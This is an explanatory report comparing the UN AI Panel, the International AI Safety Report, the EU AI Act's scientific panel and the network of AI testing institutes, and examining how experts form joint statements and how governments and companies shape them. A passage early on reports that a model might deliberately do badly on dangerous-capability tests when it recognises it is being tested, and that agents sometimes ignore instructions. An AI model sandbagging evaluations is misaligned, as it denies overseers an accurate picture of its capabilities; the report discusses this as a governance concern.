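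### What the UN Panel found

The preliminary report came out about three months after the members first met, in March 2026. In that time, they held one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety, in under 50 pages, excluding references. The Safety Report usually covers individual risks in more depth.

The Panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and it cites steep rises in test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, which tests mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

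When every leading model scores nearly 100% on a test, the test can no longer show which is more capable. A model may also have memorised the answers during training. Worse, a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities if it recognises that it is being tested.

AI agents, which plan and act with little human supervision, make all this harder. According to the Panel, there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and evidence is growing that they sometimes do not. Most current methods test a model by itself. The Panel argues that evaluators should test the whole system people use, including its tools, users and surroundings, because an agent with access to a company's email can do things that the model alone cannot.

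According to the Panel, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of the total. A few firms in two countries therefore make many decisions about safeguards, access and release that affect people everywhere. What counts as a "notable" model is a matter of judgement, but a different definition would hardly change this concentration.

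AI models also perform unevenly across languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The Panel adds that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. A government in East Africa cannot assume that a safety test run in London is a good guide to how the same model will behave at home.

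The evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel takes this as a sign that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, but the studies may also differ in method, and the Panel says elsewhere that research does not yet support a clear conclusion. An assessment is most useful on questions like this, because a minister who heard only about the American study would get a false impression.

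The benefits the report describes tend to be conditional. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease and saved thousands of them from blindness. The screening worked because a network of clinics already existed to treat the people whose scans showed a problem.

The Panel also counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, such as laws, standards and company commitments, and found that hardly anyone measures whether they work. This may be its most useful finding for governments, because a country choosing between a licensing scheme and a reporting duty has very little evidence about which would make people safer. The Panel lists the effectiveness of these instruments among the gaps in the evidence, along with AI's effect on economic growth and how much AI makes biological attacks more likely.

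### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's scientific panel of independent experts is the only one of the four groups with a formal role in enforcing a law. Article 68 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to set up the panel. The Commission decides how many experts the panel needs and selects them for their scientific or technical expertise. In 2025 it invited applications for up to 60 places, with renewable two-year terms. Members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems, must declare their interests publicly, and may not take instructions from anyone.

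The panel mainly advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The experts help the office develop methods for evaluating models and advise it on which models pose a "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. National authorities can also ask the experts for help. The panel does not have to write an annual report.

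The panel's most important power is the "qualified alert" under Article 90. It can send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of models that meet the conditions must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. An alert could therefore identify a developer that passed the threshold without notifying the Commission.

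Suppose several panel members suspect that a widely used model can help amateurs break into hospital computers. If they need more information, they can ask the Commission to demand it from the developer. The panel then sends the Commission an alert that sets out the facts and its reasons and names a contact at the company. The Commission informs the member states' representatives on the European AI Board, and can then request documents or evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts, who may include panel members. If the risk proves serious, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

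Under the Act, the Commission "may" act at each stage, so it can read an alert and do nothing. Still, an alert gives the experts' written reasons to an official who has the power to act on them, which neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel can do. The alert procedure began to apply only in August 2026, together with the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, so governments have little experience of it yet.

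### The network of institutes

The fourth group is made up of professional model testers. Britain set up the first AI safety institute in 2023. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister called it the world's first state-backed organisation dedicated to the scientific understanding of advanced AI and its risks. Other governments followed, and in November 2024 their institutes formed an international network. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

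The British institute has since replaced "safety" in its name with "security", and its American counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates. The new name is clumsy but describes the work fairly well. Many people, including the UN Panel, still call it the network of AI safety institutes.

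Each institute in the network belongs to its own government, which hires the staff, sets the priorities and decides what to publish. The members compare methods and sometimes test models together, but they publish on no fixed schedule. The network has no expert panel, no joint mandate to advise anyone and no regular assessment approved on behalf of all its members.

It is still essential to the other three because the institutes produce evidence. Their staff can spend weeks trying to make a model help with a cyberattack, sometimes before the developer has released it. An academic who reads published papers will learn of the same weakness months later, if at all. But developers can refuse to show the institutes unreleased models. Because the institutes are part of government, a ministry may also be able to delay a finding it dislikes, a risk that independent panels are supposed to avoid.

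### National bodies elsewhere

Close equivalents are hard to find outside Europe and North America. Japan, South Korea and Singapore have institutes that test models, but these are government bodies, not independent panels. Australia had a group of outside experts that contributed to the first Safety Report. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) calls it the "temporary AI expert group", so it was closer to the one-off commissions that standing bodies are meant to replace.

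China has the closest equivalent to the bodies above. In 2019 its science ministry set up a national expert committee on AI governance, chaired by the public policy scholar Xue Lan, with members from universities and companies. The committee published principles for responsible AI that year and a set of ethical norms in 2021. Its creation shows that a government outside the West saw a need for lasting expert advice well before ChatGPT. But the committee resembles them more in form than in output, because its documents set out how people should develop and use AI and do not assess the evidence on its risks.

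Most countries therefore depend on international bodies for this kind of assessment. This may be the better choice for a small country, because a national panel would have to draw on the same few specialists and the same published research.

### How the four compare

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | EU scientific panel | Institutes' network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess the capabilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them | Assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Advise the AI Office and national authorities on enforcing the AI Act | Share and improve methods of testing advanced AI |
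| Members | A chair, more than 30 writers, and advisers from 29 countries and three organisations | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Up to 60 independent experts | Government institutes and offices |
| Who appoints them | The chair picks the writers; governments and organisations nominate the advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The European Commission | Each government hires its own staff |
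| Who writes | The writing team | The members, with drafting staff | The members | Staff of the institutes |
| Who signs off | The chair | The members, by broad consensus | The panel | Each institute or its government |
| Output and timetable | A report roughly once a year, with updates in between | An annual report and thematic briefs; first full report due in 2027 | Advice and alerts, as needed | Test results and guidance, with no fixed timetable |
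| Can it test models? | No | No | Its members can, if the Commission appoints them | Yes, with limits on access |
| Can it warn a regulator? | Only by publishing | Only by publishing | Yes, through a formal alert | Each institute can tell its own government |

### Where they overlap

Governments now have both the Safety Report and the UN Panel, an arrangement close to the one Pouget and colleagues recommended in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They proposed a broad assessment under the UN and a separate annual assessment of advanced AI, led mainly by independent scientists. They thought that advanced AI needed more speed and technical depth than a UN process could manage, and that a single organisation attempting both assessments would do the narrower one badly.

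The Safety Report and the UN Panel's work already overlap. Bengio narrowed the report to frontier risks so that the Panel could cover the rest, but the Panel devoted its first brief to loss of control, which is also a frontier risk. It would have been odd for the Panel to ignore the year's most discussed incident. But if both groups continue to cover the same risks, governments will have to compare two texts with slightly different wording, and anyone who dislikes the conclusions will exploit the differences.

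The Safety Report and the UN Panel also share people. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members of the UN Panel. So is Balaraman Ravindran, whom India had nominated to the Safety Report's advisory panel by July 2025. The UN's nominee to that advisory panel, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat. The British institute coordinates the network and houses part of the Safety Report's secretariat.

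This makes it easier to coordinate the work, and few people have the right expertise anyway. But it also makes agreement between the two groups weaker evidence than it appears. The UN Panel cites the second Safety Report for several points, including the evidence dilemma and the weakness of current governance. A minister who finds the same warning in both documents may take it for two independent opinions, when they are only partly independent. Groupthink among Britain's pandemic advisers was a similar weakness.

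### What is missing

The most serious gap is between the bodies that test AI models and those that assess the evidence. The Safety Report and the UN Panel review existing research and cannot test models. The institutes can, but they have no duty to share their results with either, and some of those results are confidential. The UN Panel could therefore publish a reassuring assessment of a capability while an institute holds an unpublished test result that contradicts it. The gap is smaller in the EU because the AI Office belongs to the network of institutes and also receives the scientific panel's alerts.

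A second weakness is that, outside the EU, neither international panel has a regulator to which it can send a formal warning. The UN Panel can publish a brief that every government may read, but no government has to answer it. An institute can warn its own country's ministers, but this may help only that country. Kenya was the only African country among the network's founders, so most of the continent has no such channel.

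Military AI falls outside the UN Panel's mandate, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The armed forces of large countries have their own experts, who rarely publish. The international bodies offer everyone else no regular assessment of military uses, which are the uses of AI most likely to involve deliberate killing.

The UN Panel has noticed some of these gaps. It describes the existing meeting places for developers, governments and scientists, including the institutes' network and the AI summits, as partial and ad hoc, and suggests that these groups could hold continuous discussions on a platform at the UN. The criticism is fair, although a UN body could be expected to favour a UN solution. A permanent platform would give the people who test models and the people who assess the evidence a regular reason to meet, but it would not oblige an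 institute or a developer to share results it preferred to keep private.

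## How do experts who disagree arrive at a joint statement?

A group of experts can write a joint statement in two ways. The members can argue over a text until nobody objects strongly enough to hold it up, or each member can give a separate judgement and someone can combine the answers. Either way the group needs to agree on rules in advance, because otherwise the most senior or most stubborn member tends to decide what the statement says.

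### Words with fixed meanings

IPCC authors meet repeatedly while they write a report and try to persuade each other rather than vote, as Bommasani explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). When they cannot agree, they use standard terms to describe how unsure they are.

These terms form two scales. The confidence scale shows how well supported a finding is. Authors judge how strong the evidence is and how far it agrees, and combine the two into one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high". The likelihood scale shows how probable an outcome is. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The scales have to be separate because a person can be very confident that an outcome has a middling probability, such as the 50% chance that a fair coin lands heads.

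In 2021, for example, the IPCC assessed how far the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. It was more confident that warming would exceed 2°C (high confidence) than that it would stay below 5°C (medium confidence).

A panel on AI could write in the same way. It might judge that a certain kind of cyberattack is unlikely this year. A minister can reasonably turn to other problems if the panel has high confidence in that judgement, but has a reason to pay for more testing if the panel's confidence is low.

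The words are useful only if readers know the scale. When psychologists showed IPCC sentences to members of the public, many took "very likely" to mean well below 90%. People understood the wording better when the sentence also gave the number, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### Grading the evidence

Medical experts often disagree about a treatment because they trust different studies. Many panels that write medical guidelines, including WHO's vaccine advisers, handle this with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation).

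The panel first chooses an outcome that matters to patients, such as deaths from measles, and collects the studies that measured it. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of "high", and evidence from observational studies usually starts at "low". The panel then lowers the rating if:

- the researchers ran the studies badly;
- the results conflict;
- the people or treatments differ from the ones in question;
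- the studies are too small to give a precise answer;
- unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished.

It can raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large or grows with the dose. The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low. The panel decides separately whether to recommend the treatment, also weighing costs and what patients value.

GRADE breaks one large argument into several smaller ones, though it does not make anyone agree. Two doctors who seemed to disagree about a vaccine may find that they disagree only about how well the results of a trial in Finland apply to children in Malawi.

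Some of the evidence on AI would fit this system well. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. During mathematics practice, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students with a tutoring version that gave hints did 127% better. But the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse in a later test without help. This evidence would start at "high". An education minister in Peru might lower it a step because the students were all in one country and used an older model.

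GRADE is less useful for the most serious risks. Nobody can run a randomised trial of losing control of an AI system, so nearly all the evidence would rate low or very low, and the ratings would not separate well-founded worries from weak ones. The International AI Safety Report relies on its writers' judgement instead. According to Bommasani, the writers choose sources for their originality, impact, and openness about methods and limitations. This lets in recent work that no journal has reviewed, but outsiders cannot easily check how the writers applied the criteria.

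### Anonymous rounds

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, a coordinator sends all the experts the same questions, and each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. Experts can revise their answers, and anyone whose answer is still far from the rest explains why. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much or time runs out.

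Answers in a Delphi study are anonymous, so a young researcher can contradict a Nobel laureate, and the laureate can change an answer without embarrassment. But experts may move their answers towards the middle because that is less work than writing another justification. If they do, agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than it appears. Delphi studies also take a long time and lose participants. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a version that uses generative AI to speed up the rounds.

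In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the largest recent example on AI risk, 272 experts assessed 24 risks in late 2025. On average, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. If both took cost-effective precautions, the average estimates were still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

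Nearly all the experts rated the information and national security sectors as highly vulnerable and hotels and restaurants as much less so, but they disagreed more about the sectors in between. With a result like this, a standing body could make a joint statement about the most and least vulnerable sectors and report the rest as unsettled.

The probabilities need more caution. A catastrophe in MIT's study could be a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms, so two experts who gave the same answer may have had very different events in mind. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the actual implied chance is lower, but probably few of the experts would have given a figure close to 85% if asked for the total.

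### Asking the same people again

Surveys of AI researchers have another weakness. If the average answer changes between two surveys, the researchers may have changed their minds, or different researchers may have replied. Asking the same people repeatedly solves this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has done this since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's panel of the same name as a monthly survey of what experts and the public believe about AI and why.

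The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and think tank staff. It also surveyed 58 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and about a thousand members of the public.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Participants answered on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average expert who answered both times moved from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster from 7.50 to 7.89. Although AI was changing quickly in that period, about three quarters of the repeat forecasters stayed within one point of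 their earlier answer.

The next survey, in May and June 2026, was about harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. For the period to 2030, the median estimates were 0.08% and 1%. Separate figures for slow and rapid progress are more informative than a single forecast, because a minister can see how much of the risk depends on the speed of AI development.

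Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 now, but the panel also answers short-term questions, so over time people can see who has been right. In the spring survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median forecast was probably too cautious, because it allowed for only slightly more progress in the rest of the year.

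The wording of a question can also mislead. After the Forecasting Research Institute published its first results, readers found an error in how it had framed a question whose answer depended on the panel's own later opinion. The institute then revised the report, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. A standing body that published its questions in full would give outsiders the same chance to catch mistakes.

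### Three experts and one number

Even after a well-run survey, someone has to combine the answers. Suppose a minister wants one number for how likely AI is to cause a certain disaster in the next ten years, and three experts say 1%, 10% and 50%.

The mean is (1 + 10 + 50) / 3, or about 20%. The median is the middle answer, 10%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so the three experts' odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Their product is 1/891, and the cube root of that is about 0.104, which converts back to a probability of 0.104 / 1.104, or about 9%. The minister could instead ask for a statement that all three accept, and the only one available is that the risk is at least 1%.

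| Summary | Result | What the minister does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | About 20% | None of the experts believes this figure, and two of them think the risk is half of it or less. |
| Median | 10% | One expert thinks the disaster is as likely as not. The median would be the same if that expert had said 11% or 99%. |
| Geometric mean of odds | About 9% | The result depends heavily on the most confident sceptic. |
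| Shared floor | At least 1% | Two of the experts think the risk is at least ten times as high. |

If the sceptic, who gave the lowest answer, had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean would hardly have changed, but the geometric mean of the odds would have dropped from 9% to about 2%.

Each method has a justification. If the minister believes that one of the three experts is right but has no idea which, the mean is the correct probability to act on. The median limits the effect of a single wild answer. Using odds gives weight to the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in ten thousand, which barely affects the mean.

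When experts disagree about how likely a disaster is, the choice of which estimate to report can settle the policy. Suppose the disaster would cost £10 billion and a safeguard certain to prevent it costs £1.5 billion. If the probability is 20%, the expected loss is £2 billion and the safeguard is worth buying. If it is 10%, the expected loss is £1 billion and the safeguard isn't worth buying. An expert body that gave the minister only one of these estimates would have made much of the decision itself, even if it recommended nothing.

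Real disagreements about AI can be much wider than this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The mean of those figures is about 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%, but neither average is close to what either group believed. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved far towards the other.

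It would be better to give the minister all the answers and the reasons for them. If the expert who said 50% has seen a worrying test result, the others should see it too before anyone calculates an average. If the experts' answers differ because they disagree about how fast AI will advance, they can give a forecast for each speed, as the institute's panel did.

Experts can also split an event into steps. A 1975 American study of nuclear reactors estimated the chance of an accident by giving each component failure a probability and combining them. The three experts might find that they disagree only about whether a safeguard will hold, which somebody can test. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) warns that the method assumes people can list in advance how a system might fail. With frontier AI, experts dispute both which failures belong on the list and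 how probable each one is.

### What the AI bodies do

The UN Panel has adopted little of this so far. Its co-chair, Maria Ressa, told reporters that members had been deliberately cautious and had included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, according to The National. The report's disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". Readers cannot tell whether 39 of the 40 members supported a given sentence or only 25.

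The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also attaches no confidence levels to its findings. It lists "exponential acceleration of the technology" among possible long-term developments, in much the same format as results from controlled experiments. A two-word confidence label would have shown that these are very different kinds of claim. The members wrote this first report in a hurry, which may explain the omission, but they have time to correct it before the full report.

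The Panel's mandate covers disagreements as well as consensus, and its chapter on the economy shows how useful reporting disagreements can be. Cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply. The Panel gives both estimates, along with the median from a large survey of forecasters. It also notes that most of the disagreement in that survey remained even when the experts assumed the same speed of AI progress. They disagreed mainly about how labour markets would react, so better forecasts of AI capabilities would not have narrowed their differences much.

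Panel members also choose different words in public. In September 2026 a journalist asked several of them about a former Anthropic employee's statement that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports their answers. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that investing in fear was not very helpful. Ressa thought the truth was more nuanced than either killer robots or no problem at all. Yoshua Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolation. He also wanted the discussion to include how severe the risks are.

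These are differences of emphasis, and all three speakers wanted a calmer debate. But the differences could matter when the Panel's members have to agree on a sentence about extinction. Bengio's distinction would help, because the Panel could state jointly what experiments have found and then report separately how far members think the results extend to more powerful systems.

Other scientists have found it easier to agree by setting aside how dangerous AI is and asking which problems safety researchers should work on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) took this approach. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part in the process that produced it in May 2026, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and several governments' AI safety institutes.

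Someone who puts the risk of a disaster at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both want better tests for it. American and Chinese companies can also agree on research priorities without giving up much to each other. The 2026 version added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that preventing harm was not enough. For child safety, it concluded that the science was already fairly mature and that the main obstacle was getting companies to adopt common standards.

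The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports a high level of agreement, but people who travel to a conference on AI safety probably already think the subject is important. The contributors took part as individuals, and Bengio sat on the steering committee, so their opinion is not wholly separate from those of the UN Panel and the Safety Report. A minister also can't learn from a research agenda how worried to be.

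### Does consensus hide the worst cases?

Climate researchers have criticized consensus as a method. According to Bommasani, who cites 2007 work by Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues, IPCC authors can agree most easily on expected outcomes for which they have numbers. More extreme possibilities, for which the numbers are poor, may then get less attention or be left out.

The standard example is the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because scientists could not yet model it well enough to agree. The report mentioned the omission, but many readers remembered only the range. Similarly, the shared floor of 1% is true and acceptable to everyone but leaves out what most worries some of the experts.

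The danger is probably greater for AI. Bommasani points out that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a rule that includes only points of wide agreement would tend to exclude the subject on which governments most need advice. The UN Panel does address extreme risks, warning of possible "catastrophic outcomes", but it doesn't say how likely it thinks they are.

Experts can jointly warn governments about a severe outcome without agreeing on its probability. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a likely range for sea level rise and separately described a rise approaching two metres by 2100, which its scientists considered improbable but could not rule out. A panel on AI could do the same for loss of control or an engineered pandemic.

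### Dissent, groupthink and a young field

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American think tank that generally opposes regulation, attacked consensus from the other side. Soon after the Bletchley summit, CEI's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* repeated several criticisms of the IPCC: that its reports are too pessimistic, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments fill the author teams with people who share their views. CEI also feared that companies might eventually need an AI panel's approval before releasing models.

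None of the four bodies now advising governments has that power. The charge that consensus exaggerates danger is also hard to reconcile with Oppenheimer's criticism that it plays danger down. Both could be right about different passages, but together they give little reason to think that consensus always errs in one direction.

Groupthink is a fairer worry, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found it among Britain's own pandemic advisers. One way to reduce it is to have members record their own estimates before the discussion starts, as in a Delphi study, so that nobody has to contradict the chair to have their view counted. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, and its authors can set out rival interpretations in the text. Under the rules of the first Safety Report, advisers who still objected could have their view noted. The option to record dissent only helps if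 people use it, and a scientist who wants an invitation to the next report may keep quiet.

It may also be too early for a joint statement. Climate scientists had decades of measurements when the IPCC began, but researchers still argue about how to measure what an AI model can do. A premature statement could lead governments to base rules on a guess. For example, experts disagree about computing thresholds like the one in the EU's AI Act. Some defend them, others consider them a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures. An expert body that had firmly endorsed computing power as the measure of risk in 2023 might now find it awkward to change its position, even though recent progress has depended less on making models bigger.

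Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely and reached consensus only through long effort. He adds that people who disagree about a risk can agree on how to study it. For example, experts dispute how dangerous it is to release a model's weights, but many accept that they should ask how much danger the release adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. This limited consensus keeps them from arguing about different questions.

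He proposes giving the work to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He argues that the Safety Report summarises evidence well but was never meant to create agreement among scientists, and that no other institution creates it. He wrote this before the UN created its Panel. NeurIPS would start with three trials: a year-round working group, a special track for papers that try to resolve disputes, and debates with surveys of the researchers before and after. Suitable early topics would be which tests of AI models to trust and which thresholds should trigger regulation.

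NeurIPS could reach far more researchers than a panel of 40, but it depends heavily on money from the AI industry, which has an obvious interest in its conclusions. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this conflict of interest through rules like those it uses for reviewing papers, which seems optimistic when the subject is regulation of its sponsors. Its attendees also know much more about building models than about epidemics or labour markets. He concedes that several groups seeking consensus at once could fragment opinion, a risk that has grown now that the UN Panel and the Singapore meetings exist.

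The surveys are the most useful part of his plan, and the UN Panel could adopt them without waiting for NeurIPS. Before each annual report, it could ask a few hundred researchers about its most disputed findings and print the full spread of answers next to its own text. A minister could then see whether a cautious sentence reflected real agreement among scientists or was only the wording that the Panel's 40 members could accept.

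## How much say should governments and companies have over the experts?

An expert body needs governments to take its reports seriously and companies to share what they know, but both have a stake in the conclusions. Existing bodies handle this in very different ways. Governments approve the summaries of climate and biodiversity assessments, while engineers from industry help write some of the advice on protecting the ozone layer. No committee of governments oversees the UN Panel, and a few of its members work for technology companies.

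### How the climate and biodiversity bodies share power

The IPCC has a counterpart for nature, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). In both, a plenary of all member governments decides what a report will cover and approves its outline. Governments nominate authors, and a smaller group elected by the plenary chooses among them. The authors write a draft, revise it after other scientists comment, and revise it again after governments comment too.

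The approval meeting comes at the end and usually lasts about a week. Delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room. If a delegate objects to a sentence, the others look for wording that nobody opposes, and they usually cut the sentence if they can't find any. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without editing it. The authors can refuse a change to the summary that contradicts the full report, so in principle governments can remove true statements from the summary but not add false ones.

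Pouget and colleagues describe IPBES as more flexible than the IPCC. The IPBES plenary usually examines the summary in less detail, and it sets up working groups as needed, whereas the IPCC's are fixed.

All this takes time. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a cycle usually takes six to seven years at the IPCC and three at IPBES. The last complete IPCC cycle took longer, from 2015 to 2023, and involved more than 700 authors, according to Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*. They expect the next cycle to end in 2029 or 2030.

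### What approval gains and costs

Governments accept the week of haggling because an approved summary is useful to them later. Countries also negotiate climate agreements by consensus, and Buck and colleagues note that delegates to those talks seldom question the IPCC's official findings. A delegate from an oil-exporting country can hardly call a finding unsettled in November if a colleague from the same ministry approved it in March. Pouget and colleagues think the meetings are also valuable because the officials who attend go on to work on other negotiations and domestic policy.

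The drawback of government approval is that some of the most useful material gets removed. In April 2014, delegates approving the IPCC's summary on cutting emissions removed figures that grouped countries by income, because some governments feared that the same groups would be used in talks about who should cut most. Robert Stavins, who helped write the chapter on international cooperation, estimated that delegates had deleted almost three quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read. Critics have also accused the IPCC of understating risks to reach a compromise.

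Governments that have to agree on everything can also block changes to the process. Buck and colleagues point out that even a policy on how authors may use AI tools would need the member governments' consensus. In 2024 and 2025 those governments met several times without agreeing on when the next reports were due.

Giving governments a say in the text also doesn't guarantee that they will stay. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave both the IPCC and IPBES, although American delegates had helped approve IPCC summaries for more than thirty years. Approval may still have been worthwhile for the other countries.

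The delay alone would be a serious problem for AI, because even a three-year cycle would produce reports about models that hardly anyone still used.

### Engineers on the ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has panels of experts who report at least every four years. One of them, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, advises on whether countries can do without a particular chemical. Engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals sit on this panel and its committees, alongside academics and officials.

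If a country asks for permission to keep making a banned chemical for asthma inhalers, a committee checks whether a safe and affordable alternative exists and whether factories could make enough of it. The panel then recommends an answer, and the treaty's member governments decide. Governments ask the questions and nominate experts, but they do not edit the report. The experts who write it try to reach consensus and include any minority view.

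An atmospheric chemist can show that a solvent damages the ozone layer but probably does not know whether a substitute will clean a circuit board. The engineer who runs the cleaning line knows, but may work for a company that wants to delay a ban. Relying on industry engineers has still worked fairly well because manufacturers that had developed substitutes stood to profit from a ban, so their engineers had good reason to object if a rival claimed that no alternative existed. The questions were also narrow enough to settle by trying the substitute.

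On some questions about AI, engineers from several developers could usefully advise a panel and correct each other. They could say, for example, how much a safeguard slows a model down or how long it would take to install. This would work less well for the question of whether frontier models are becoming too dangerous to release. The leading developers compete with each other, but they all sell frontier models, and none has an obvious commercial reason to argue that governments should restrict the whole industry. A company that sells smaller models might have one, which is an argument for inviting more than the largest firms.

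### Two proposals for AI

Pouget and colleagues addressed these trade-offs in 2024 by proposing two reports, a broad one under the UN and an independent one on advanced AI, so that neither would have to satisfy everyone. They wanted governments closely involved in the UN's report, much as they are in the IPCC's, even if it took several years.

They warned in their paper that if scientists alone wrote a technical report under the UN's name, its material on risk might be watered down, and it would lack the political support that comes from involving all member states.

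Pouget and colleagues found no ideal host for the independent report. The network of AI safety institutes was the natural successor to the British-led effort, but its future was uncertain. The OECD had done similar work well, but most countries are not members. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations, was less politically contentious but had weaker funding. Whichever body hosted it, they wanted the independent report to share some advisers and staff with the UN report, but not so many that the UN's politics slowed it down.

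The British-led report had already given governments a voice by including their dissent. Ireland's representative thought the 2024 interim version was too negative in tone, and the scientists kept their text but the report included a brief note of the objection.

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to get the benefits of both reports from a single body. They were responding to a March 2025 UN draft that proposed an advisory committee of 40 people and an expert committee of 20. They would replace the 40 people with a council of 40 states, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms. The council would have seats for each region and would by custom include the leading AI countries. It would approve the experts and the annual report.

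The 15 to 20 experts would write the report. They would aim for consensus and include every credible position on a disputed point. Morse and colleagues would bar anyone who currently works for a government or company, or earns significant money consulting for one, but would admit former employees.

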